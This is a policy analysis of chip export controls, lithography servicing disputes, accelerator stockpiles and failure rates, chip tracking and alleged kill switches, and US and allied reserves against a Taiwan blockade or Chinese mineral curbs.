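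In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. China has no EUV machines, and there is no public evidence that ASML can remotely disable the DUV machines there. A chipmaker that feared a shutdown command could try to isolate its machines from outside networks, but it would lose remote diagnosis. ASML is more clearly able to withhold software updates and remote help, though this would take longer to have an effect. The House Select Committee has recommended location tracking for exported tools, which would help reveal whether machines had been moved but wouldn't disable them.

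### Chinese substitutes

In 2015 the Chinese government set targets for making immersion lithography machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. When the House Select Committee published its findings, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable machine of either type. A subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier had reportedly built a DUV prototype, which SMIC was testing. Other SiCarrier subsidiaries make etching tools, optical machinery, and *photoresist*, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

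Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for Chinese toolmakers. China's national chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and a SiCarrier subsidiary raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of its shares. The committee thinks Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use. By its figures, their share of the Chinese market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, mostly outside lithography.

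According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower, and China couldn't quickly build enough of them to replace all its Japanese ones. But if its imported lithography machines stopped working, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years. Lithography machines and their parts are therefore the most valuable equipment to stockpile, since China could more easily survive a cut-off of etching tools.

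Stockpiling may have slowed the development of substitutes. CSIS suggests that the surge in imports temporarily slowed growth in demand for domestic tools, which would explain why Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew more slowly after 2021, though it finds other explanations plausible too. A cut-off of parts and service would push chipmakers toward domestic tools, because even a mediocre domestic machine is more useful than an ASML machine that no one can repair.

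### The dispute over Dutch servicing

American toolmakers can't service advanced Chinese factories without a licence, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, even for machines the companies can no longer sell to China. American critics object because the servicing keeps those factories running and gives foreign competitors an advantage. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk.

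ASML's 2024 annual report highlighted seven repair centres, including one in Beijing, and news reports describe significant upgrades there. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of these applications when the House Select Committee reviewed them. ASML can usually supply such customers from the Netherlands instead, so the American government can't end the servicing unless the Dutch government agrees or the United States claims jurisdiction over Dutch products.

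Congress may now choose the latter. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April 2026 by Republican and Democratic senators, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own controls to their companies' products. The main provisions of the Senate text are these:

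- *Machines.* A licence requirement with a policy of denial would cover all DUV immersion machines sent anywhere in China. It would also cover cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools, and the tools that make vertical connections through silicon, which HBM requires.
- *Named companies.* Much broader limits would apply to factories that belong to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei, along with their affiliates and partners. Chinese toolmakers would fall under the same limits, so they would lose foreign components.
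- *Servicing.* The definition includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice, whether in person or remote.
- *Exceptions.* Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate could keep buying and servicing machines under the countrywide controls. Tools could also escape these controls if China already makes comparable ones in large enough volumes, unless the bill names them or they already need a licence for China.

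The servicing ban would cover NXT:1980i machines in every Chinese-owned factory, including those that make only older chips, which would make it much harder to keep a hidden reserve of machines in ordinary factories. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers. The Senate text looks broad enough to stop deliveries to the named companies, because it covers foreign products that contain any American content or chips presumed to be made with American technology. Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little more than the minimum.

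European governments strongly oppose the bill. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that he also announced a direct appeal to Congress. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to a POLITICO story relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said European controls had no leakage and that allies should agree on controls together.

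JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk. The Chinese government could also punish companies for complying with the controls, under regulations it issued in April 2026 against foreign extraterritorial measures.

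Allies have refused to go along with American restrictions before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told companies to resume, and the administration withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk calls the comparison imperfect, because the United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over chip tools for years, and both countries already accept some American jurisdiction over smuggled tools.

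### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Supporters then tried to pass it faster through the annual defence bill. In August, the Senate's version of that bill contained three export-control measures, including limits on chipmaking equipment, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. On 5 December, 葉 reported that Congress was trying to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill and vote on it before the holiday recess. The White House had told European officials that the initiative came from Congress alone.

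The bill is written in the expectation that buyers will use the delay to stockpile. The administration could extend the 150-day deadline for allies once, by up to 90 days, but it would have to report what it had done in the meantime to prevent stockpiling. It would also have to certify that the extension served national security despite the risk of more stockpiling.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall around the end of May 2027 and the extended one in late August. With an 18-month delivery lag, a lithography machine ordered when senators introduced the bill in April 2026 wouldn't arrive until about October 2027, so Chinese chipmakers would have to rely on machines they had already ordered unless ASML could deliver faster. Lasers and other spare parts are smaller and probably quicker to obtain, which makes them more practical to stockpile before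 the deadline.

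## How long a stockpile keeps an AI programme running and competitive

An AI programme can keep using its installed chips for years after deliveries stop, but it will fall further and further behind a rival that can still buy new ones. Even a programme that is far behind may have enough compute to build a particular system. How long a stockpile remains useful therefore depends on how fast the hardware fails, how fast the rival adds compute and how much compute the programme's goal requires.

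### How fast accelerators fail

Most failure data count interruptions to training. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators and usually stops when one of them fails. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, on the 16,384 Nvidia H100s training its Llama 3 model. It attributed almost 60 percent of them to the accelerators themselves. At that rate, about 10 percent of the chips would have a fault each year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a best figure of 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 accelerators, or about 5 failures per 100 chips per year.

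Many of these faults can be fixed with a restart or a minor repair. A stockpile's loss rate should count only the chips that never return to service, and it depends on who can repair them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed the vendor to fix them. If every failure were permanent, the owner would lose 22 to 46 percent of its hardware in a year. That is a worst case, since technicians can fix some faults themselves and strip broken servers for parts. A yearly loss of about 10 percent seems reasonable for an owner with decent repair shops.

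*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of error records from Delta, an American supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 chips. Memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip's hardware. The weakest component was a small management processor inside the chip, which runs Nvidia's own firmware. The paper also estimated that a large system would need 5 to 20 percent extra accelerators to cover for those out of service. A programme that needs 100,000 working accelerators would therefore need to own 105,000 to 120,000. Newer chips aren't necessarily more robust. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s.

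There is much less evidence on how long accelerators last. Two and a half years of records can't show how a chip performs after seven years. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Owners usually have a commercial reason to replace chips before they wear out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that Blackwell chips had largely replaced the H100 and H200 in Nvidia's sales within about a year. After a cut-off, owners can't buy newer chips, so they keep the old ones as long as they work.

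### Keeping pace with a growing rival

Suppose a programme gets no new chips and loses a fraction of its stock each year, while its rival keeps growing. The programme's compute, as a share of the rival's, falls from *s₀* to *s₁* in

*t = ln(s₀/s₁) / (ln g + d)* years.

*g* is the factor by which the rival's compute grows each year, and *d* is the programme's yearly loss rate. With *g* = 2.5 and *d* = 0.1, a programme falls from a third of its rival's compute to a tenth in 1.2 years.

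The most recent estimates of *g* are close to 2.5. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in a headline of 18 November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, the programme's share halves about every eight months, so doubling a stockpile before the cut-off delays this decline by only about eight months.

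World totals may be the wrong measure, though. Most AI compute is still outside the leading developers, as Epoch AI points out, so their compute can grow faster than the world total as they take a larger share of it. This can last only a few years, after which their growth depends more directly on chip production. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| What the programme has to keep up with (Epoch AI's estimates) | Yearly growth | Time from a third to a tenth, with *d* = 0.1 |
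|---|---:|---:|
| World compute capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 14 months |
| World compute capacity since 2022 | 3.3× | 11 months |
| Largest single data centre since August 2024 | 3.3× | 11 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 8 months |

Domestic production can change these results a great deal. Let *f* be the programme's domestic output as a fraction of the compute that its rival installs. If both grow at the same rate, the formula becomes

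*t = ln[(s₀ − f)/(s₁ − f)] / (ln g + d)*.

In the long run, the programme's share settles at *f*. With *g* = 2.6 and domestic output at 5 percent of the rival's, the share takes 20 months instead of 14 to fall from a third to a tenth. At 8 percent it takes 29 months, and at 10 percent the share never quite falls to a tenth. A small domestic industry can therefore be worth more than a big increase in the stockpile.

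China is probably near the lower end of this range. Huawei may make about 1.3 million accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs (Google's accelerators) with as much compute as two million H100s in the third quarter alone, and that Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the world total, so TPUs probably make up no more than about two-fifths of new compute. If so, the world is adding the equivalent of at least 20 million H100s a year, and Huawei's output would be about 6 percent of that even if every Ascend matched an H100. Other Chinese chipmakers add to China's total, but many of Huawei's chips are much less powerful than an H100.

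Keeping *f* constant is also hard, because domestic output has to grow as fast as the rival's purchases. If output starts at 5 percent but doesn't grow, the programme gains only about two months compared with having no domestic production. The shortage of domestic memory therefore affects China's endurance more than the size of its existing stock does.

### Reaching a fixed capability

A government may care less about its rank than about a particular result, such as a model that can find serious flaws in any software. The compute this takes doesn't grow because a rival buys more chips. It shrinks as developers find more efficient methods. If software efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, a programme with compute *C* reaches a goal that now requires *N* after

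*t = ln(N/C) / (ln a − d)* years.

If efficiency triples each year and *d* = 0.1, a programme with a tenth of the compute it needs makes up the shortfall in about 2.3 years. Each further factor of ten in the shortfall adds another 2.3 years.

The same stock can therefore be too small to keep up with a rival but still enough to reach the goal. A programme might start with a third of its rival's compute and a tenth of what the goal requires. Its compute falls to a tenth of the rival's after 14 months and about 3 percent after 28 months, when it nevertheless reaches the goal. The rival, which has both new chips and better software, gets there in seven months. The cut-off preserves the rival's 21-month lead but doesn't stop the programme from gaining the capability.

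The programme can shorten the wait by training for longer. The formula assumes a training run of fixed length, such as three months. If the programme accepts a nine-month run, it needs only a third as much hardware and can start after 1.2 years instead of 2.3. It finishes about seven months earlier, but the run ties up its chips and is exposed to failures for three times as long.

Hardware losses matter much more to a programme waiting for better software than to one racing a rival. In a race, the rival's growth has a much larger effect than chip failures. The waiting programme has to keep its old chips working until the software improves, and any chips it loses offset some of the gains from that software.

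| Yearly loss rate *d* | Half the chips gone after | From a third to a tenth of the rival's compute (*g* = 2.6) | From a tenth of the needed compute to the goal (*a* = 3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 7 years | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.24 (IBM's lower rate, no repairs) | 2.9 years | 1.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.62 (IBM's upper rate, no repairs) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 4.8 years |

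Spare parts and repair skills are therefore a good investment for a programme with a fixed goal, but a poor one if the main aim is to stay competitive.

### Does software keep improving without new chips?

The 2.3-year result depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency only doubles each year, the wait is 3.9 years, and if it improves by 50 percent a year, the wait is 7.5 years. If it improves by only 10 percent a year, hardware losses cancel the gains and the programme never reaches its target.

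An AI programme can probably make some progress without much compute. Researchers can read published methods for free, download open models and train their own models on the answers of better ones. CSIS expects China to work on algorithms that need less compute because hardware is its weak point. Chinese developers have also stayed fairly close to the frontier with far fewer chips than their American competitors. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

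But those developers had access to foreign compute while they did this, much of it rented. When the rule of November 2026 threatened that access, Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next model. To test a new method, researchers have to train models with it, often many times and at more than one scale. They also increasingly use AI to do the research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A programme with a fixed stock of chips can't sustain that growth for long.

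Some of what looks like software progress comes from new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper and better chips, so a programme that can't buy them won't get the full benefit. The wide range is another reason not to rely heavily on a single value of *a*.

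In a more pessimistic model, progress slows as the programme's chips fall further behind. Suppose efficiency starts out tripling each year, but the rate of improvement (the logarithm of *a*) halves every year. The total gain then never exceeds a factor of about five, so the programme could reach a goal that needs three times its compute, if its hardware lasted, but not one that needs ten times. Whether the programme reaches its goal in a couple of years or never may depend on how freely ideas cross borders, which a cut-off of chips does not restrict.

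### Putting all the chips in one project

Chinese chips belong to many companies, though the discussion so far has treated a national stock as if one developer controlled it. Barath Harithas, who made the CSIS count of Chinese accelerators, thinks China could eventually match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, and possibly a million, by pooling its accelerators for one developer.

Concentrating chips in one developer helps a lot, but only once. If the leading developer has a fifth of the national stock and the government gives it the rest, its compute rises fivefold. With *g* = 2.6, it falls behind a rival about 18 months later than it otherwise would. If software efficiency triples each year, it also reaches a fixed goal about 19 months sooner. After that, there are no more domestic chips to transfer, and the formulas apply as before. The rival can concentrate its chips too,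 and has plenty to draw on because most of the world's compute is outside the leading developers.

Harithas expects the strategy to fail in the long run, because by 2030 a single leading model may need millions of chips. It could fail sooner. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was the equivalent of 100,000 H100s that September, and at the same pace it would reach two million around March 2027. Two million is also about the highest plausible estimate for all the Nvidia compute in mainland China at the end of 2025. The largest centre in Epoch AI's published findings has the equivalent of 700,000. Huawei's chips and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would give China some more time.

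China's official programme for pooling compute also looks small. The National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, had a target of 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60 percent in designated hub areas. The full target equals about 75,000 H100s at the conversion rate Harithas uses for the big American developers. He suspects the target may be a deliberate understatement, and that China could hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters.

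Large clusters also waste more of their compute. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, with 100,000 accelerators, the first failure would probably come within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years divided by 100,000 links is 26 minutes, but five years is a pessimistic assumption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a failure rate of 0.057 percent of links per month at Alibaba, which would mean a failure about every 13 hours among 100,000 links. Developers limit the lost work by regularly saving the model's state and resuming from the last copy after a failure. According to the same paper, common ways of doing this take up 12 to 43 percent of training time.

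China's H800s, H20s and Ascends run at different speeds and partly on different software, so they are hard to combine in a single training run. If these differences reduce the combined compute by 30 percent, the fivefold gain falls to 3.5-fold and the 18 months to 14.

### Taking chips away from customers

A developer can also free up compute for training by serving fewer customers. If it raises the share of its chips used for research and training from 40 to 80 percent, it doubles the compute for its main project and gains about eight months in the race. It also loses revenue, and probably loses some users permanently. A state that regards the project as vital to its security could cover the loss, but a private company would struggle to justify it.

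Moving chips from inference to training gains less if the chips are H20s. An H20 can do only about a tenth as much training as an H100, but it has more and faster memory and can generate text about as quickly, so Nikkei Asia's figure of a fifth for inference is probably too low. Using an H20 for training therefore wastes most of its value, and it is better to keep China's H20s serving customers and free H800s and newer chips for training. If AI agents do much of the research, the project itself also needs inference, and the developer may not want to cut it at all.

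Owners normally retire old chips because new ones do the same work with less power and space. In a shortage, almost any working chip is worth the electricity it uses, so electricity is a smaller problem than people often suppose. Epoch AI's figures for its largest known data centre, 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, imply about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $1,100 a year. H200s in mainland China were selling for over $100,000 each in October 2026.

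The power available at a single site limits how far a programme can rely on old, weak chips. Even if each H20 needed only half as much power as an H100, the roughly one million H20s required to match 100,000 H100s for training would need five times as much power in total. A programme that can afford to use so many chips may still be unable to find a site with a large enough grid connection.

### What the supplier can do after delivery

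The formulas assume that a supplier has no control over a chip once it is delivered. But Nvidia controls the software that its chips depend on, and it could withhold updates. The chips would run as fast as before on existing versions, but their owner would lose fixes for bugs and security flaws, along with improvements that make new kinds of model run faster. The owner could write some of these updates itself or copy them from customers abroad. If losing them cut the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 2.7-fold, the programme with a tenth of the necessary compute would need about three more months. Losing updates would be a nuisance, but much less serious than losing service for a chip factory.

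Suppliers can also interfere by tracking chips. In 2025 Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that *neoclouds* (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use the tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. BIS can use the records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't make clear whether the requirement includes older equipment. It also warns against treating the tool as a remote shutdown system.

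One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

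The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking on exported AI chips. The Commerce Department would have to write rules for either tracking their location or counting them. The bill's options range from inspections and company declarations to signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

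As of early December the bill was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The same package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also includes the MATCH Act, which would now require a licence for servicing restricted tools instead of banning it.

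Tracking would mainly make new smuggling harder. It would do little about the chips China already has, because the American government knows that the legal ones are there, and the owner of a smuggled chip can keep it off outside networks. In the endurance formula, smuggled chips have the same effect as domestic production, so stopping them lowers *f*. That could matter because a steady supply equal to even a few percent of the rival's purchases adds months of endurance.

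Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their own customers before it allocates chips, and it can take chips back if the data centre meant for them is late, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. These terms also discourage idle reserves, because a company can't easily order more chips than it has room to install.

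### Could Nvidia switch the chips off?

Remote shutdown would be far more damaging than tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (Xinhua, 2025). Its statement included no technical evidence. American lawmakers were calling for tracking functions in exported chips at the time, so the Chinese government had a reason to ask even if it had found nothing in the H20.

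Nvidia immediately denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), stating that its chips have no such functions and shouldn't have any. It argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia contrasted such hardware with optional software that the user controls.

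Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a secret switch is plausible, since discovery of one would destroy its business abroad, and there is no public evidence of one. A Chinese buyer still can't be sure, because it is extremely difficult to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. The distinction between optional software and outside control has also become less clear since 2025, because Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

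Isolating chips from the internet should block a shutdown command sent from outside, but not a timer or a licence that expires. A shutdown that disabled half of a programme's accelerators would set it back about eight months against its competitors and delay its reaching a fixed goal by about the same. Disabling all of them would immediately end the programme's use of foreign chips, however many it had stored. Buying more of the same chip does not protect against this risk, so a government that takes it seriously has reason to prefer domestic chips even when they are considerably worse.

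## American and allied reserves against a loss of Taiwan's chips or China's minerals

American companies own far more accelerators than Chinese companies, but most of theirs come from Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. China also refines most of the world's rare earths and several other materials that chipmakers use. American and allied governments have begun to build mineral reserves, but none is known to keep a large reserve of AI chips.

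### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop

TSMC makes the processors for nearly all American accelerators, and many other Taiwanese companies build them into servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

Accelerators are light and valuable enough to export by air, so a blockade would have to stop flights as well as ships. Taiwan's imports are easier to stop. Natural gas generates about half of the island's electricity, arrives by sea, and would run out in less than two weeks without deliveries. A blockade of more than a few weeks could therefore also stop chip production. After the war between the United States and Iran exposed this weakness, Taiwan's chipmakers asked their government to stockpile gas and helium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese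 chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas*. A war over Taiwan might also do damage to the factories that outlasts the fighting.

The main alternative is TSMC's site in Arizona, where the company plans ten chip factories and two advanced packaging plants for $265 billion (Hart, 2026, *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*). The first factory already makes 4-nanometre chips in volume. If it started 20,000 wafers a month, got 60 large dies from each and discarded 30 percent of them, it would make about 10 million good dies a year, enough for five million accelerators with two dies each. Even at half that output, Arizona could supply dies for 2.5 million accelerators a year in an emergency.

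The United States is less able to package chips than to make wafers. According to *Taiwan & TSMC*, an anonymous analysis by pq-cybarg, TSMC flies Arizona wafers back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, and its American packaging plants have made little progress. If that is right, a blockade would leave American companies with dies they could not package. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because the site is short of workers and water.

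Memory would be less of a problem at first, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM in South Korea. But very little HBM comes from the United States. Micron, the only American producer, has large plants in Taiwan. It makes less than 2 percent of its memory chips in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

### How long American companies could manage

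There is no reliable public count of the accelerators that American companies hold uninstalled. The number is probably small, because these companies have been short of compute for years and install what they get. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta keeps finding uses for more compute than it has built, and notes that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed the shortage on a lack of chips rather than power. The closest thing to a reserve is hardware in transit or awaiting installation. If an accelerator takes two months to get from the packaging plant to a working data centre, about two months' supply is on its way at any time, and some of that would still be in Taiwan when a blockade began.

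Chips already installed would keep working, so a cut-off would hurt American companies mainly by stopping them from adding the compute they are counting on. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, capacity would rise almost fivefold in that time. If deliveries stopped completely, American companies would end the 20 months with about a fifth of the compute they had planned for. A reserve equal to three months of current deliveries would raise that share to a quarter.

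They would not quickly lose their lead over China, though. Even if every Huawei Ascend matched an H100 and Huawei doubled its output every year, the company would need until early 2030 to make the 20 million or more that the world now adds in a year. The American government could also pool the surviving chips, which might leave the leading project with more compute than before the blockade.

The rest of the economy would suffer more. TechSpot describes a classified industry report that projected a shock on the scale of the Great Depression if Taiwan's chip supply were cut. That supply includes chips for cars, phones and machinery as well as accelerators.

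### China's mineral controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned sales of both to American buyers, along with antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond. In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths, and in October it added five more. The October rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and required case-by-case approval for use in advanced chips and the machines that make them.

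| Material | Use in chips and data centres | Chinese restriction in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power chips, lasers for optical links | Ban on sales to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Germanium | Thin layers in transistors, optical fibre | Same as gallium |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings inside etching machines | Licence required |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Magnets that stay strong when hot, for motors | Licence required |
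| Erbium, ytterbium | Optical amplifiers, industrial lasers | October 2025 controls suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the dates for gallium and germanium, and a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), gives the January date for the October controls. The ban on sales to American military users never lapsed, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The licence requirements for the first seven rare earths also stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

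The controls caused shortages in 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), some American manufacturers had to slow production. CSIS's *Project Vault* reports that Ford stopped making its Explorer for lack of rare earths. Both suspensions first ran for a year, and in November 2026 China extended each by only two months. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) think the timing roughly follows the trade truce with the United States. A short suspension with a known end date gives civilian buyers a reason to stock up, at least if Chinese exporters can get licences quickly enough.

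Chipmakers need very little of some of these materials. A layer of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick across a 300-millimetre wafer would weigh about 0.02 grams. Even if deposition wasted 90 percent of the germanium, 1.2 million wafers would need only about 230 kilograms. At $5,000 a kilogram, several times the price before the 2023 controls, that would cost a little over $1 million. Optical fibre and infrared lenses use far more germanium, and rare earth magnets are a much bigger problem for carmakers and arms manufacturers than for chip factories.

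### Project Vault and the allied reserves

The United States has kept a National Defense Stockpile since 1939 to supply arms manufacturers. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a commercial counterpart, Project Vault, funded by a loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) and about $2 billion of private money. A private company, VaultCo, runs the reserve. Manufacturers pay a fee for the right to buy specified minerals at set prices during a shortage, and commodity traders find the material. *Demand-led Reserves* (Woolcott, 2026) reports that the traders Glencore and Mercuria have each committed $500 million and that the customers include Boeing and the data-storage company Western Digital.

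VaultCo was still at an early stage in October, when its chair, Brett Lambert, said a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers might receive loans totaling up to $1 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步* (2026). There is no public target for how many days of demand the whole reserve should cover. Spread evenly over the 60 eligible minerals, the $12 billion budget comes to $200 million each, which would buy a great deal of gallium but very little copper. *Project Vault*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, cites an estimate that a 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, about 40 percent of the budget, although China does not dominate the copper market.

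The center also argues that the project's aims conflict. VaultCo would have to buy many minerals from China to fill the reserve quickly, but it would have to pay more and wait longer to support new mines and refineries elsewhere. The traders that fill the reserve also profit from the price swings it is meant to reduce, and small suppliers may not be able to afford the fees. EXIM's legal authority was due to expire on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

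American arms and aircraft manufacturers are more immediately worried that VaultCo will compete with them for scarce material and raise prices. EXIM rejects this and calls the project a "shock absorber", according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). VaultCo will probably raise prices while it is buying, and it can lower them only later, when it sells.

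Japan and South Korea have more experience with mineral reserves. Japan's usual target for rare metals is 60 days of domestic demand, with up to 180 days for those at greatest risk, though it doesn't publish how much of each it holds. South Korea has been working to raise its average from 54 days to 100. The European Union has mostly left stockpiling to member states and companies, but in December 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a pilot joint stockpile.

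These allied reserves may matter more to AI than Project Vault does, because VaultCo stores minerals for manufacturers in the United States, while most factories that make accelerators and HBM are in Taiwan and South Korea. If those factories ran out of a Chinese material, American developers would lose chips even if American warehouses were full.

### Storing minerals, chips or factories

Minerals are generally the cheapest to store. Metal ingots keep for years, though some refined materials degrade and must be replaced regularly. Raw ore lasts longer but is of little use in an emergency if only China can refine it.

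Finished accelerators would be far more expensive to stockpile. The largest cloud companies each spend more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure, according to CSIS. If one of them spends $100 billion a year and half goes to accelerators, a three-month reserve would cost $12.5 billion, slightly more than all of Project Vault. Holding that reserve would cost $5 billion a year in lost value and interest, at the rates assumed earlier for idle chips.

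Dies are much cheaper than accelerators. Those that Huawei obtained from TSMC cost about $170 each. Nvidia could keep a large stock of dies outside Taiwan for the price of a small stock of accelerators, but it would also need HBM and a packaging plant to use them.

| What is stored (illustrative) | Loss of value | Cost | What it provides |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Germanium for 1.2 million wafers | Slow | $1 million | The germanium layers in those wafers |
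| Copper | Slow | $4.9 billion | 60 days of supply |
| Accelerators for one large cloud company | About a third per year | $12.5 billion | Three months of purchases |
| One million dies at $500 each | About as fast as accelerators | $0.5 billion | 500,000 two-die accelerators, with memory and packaging |
| One more plant in Arizona | Slower, but idle staff and machines are costly | About $22 billion | Output for as long as it has supplies |

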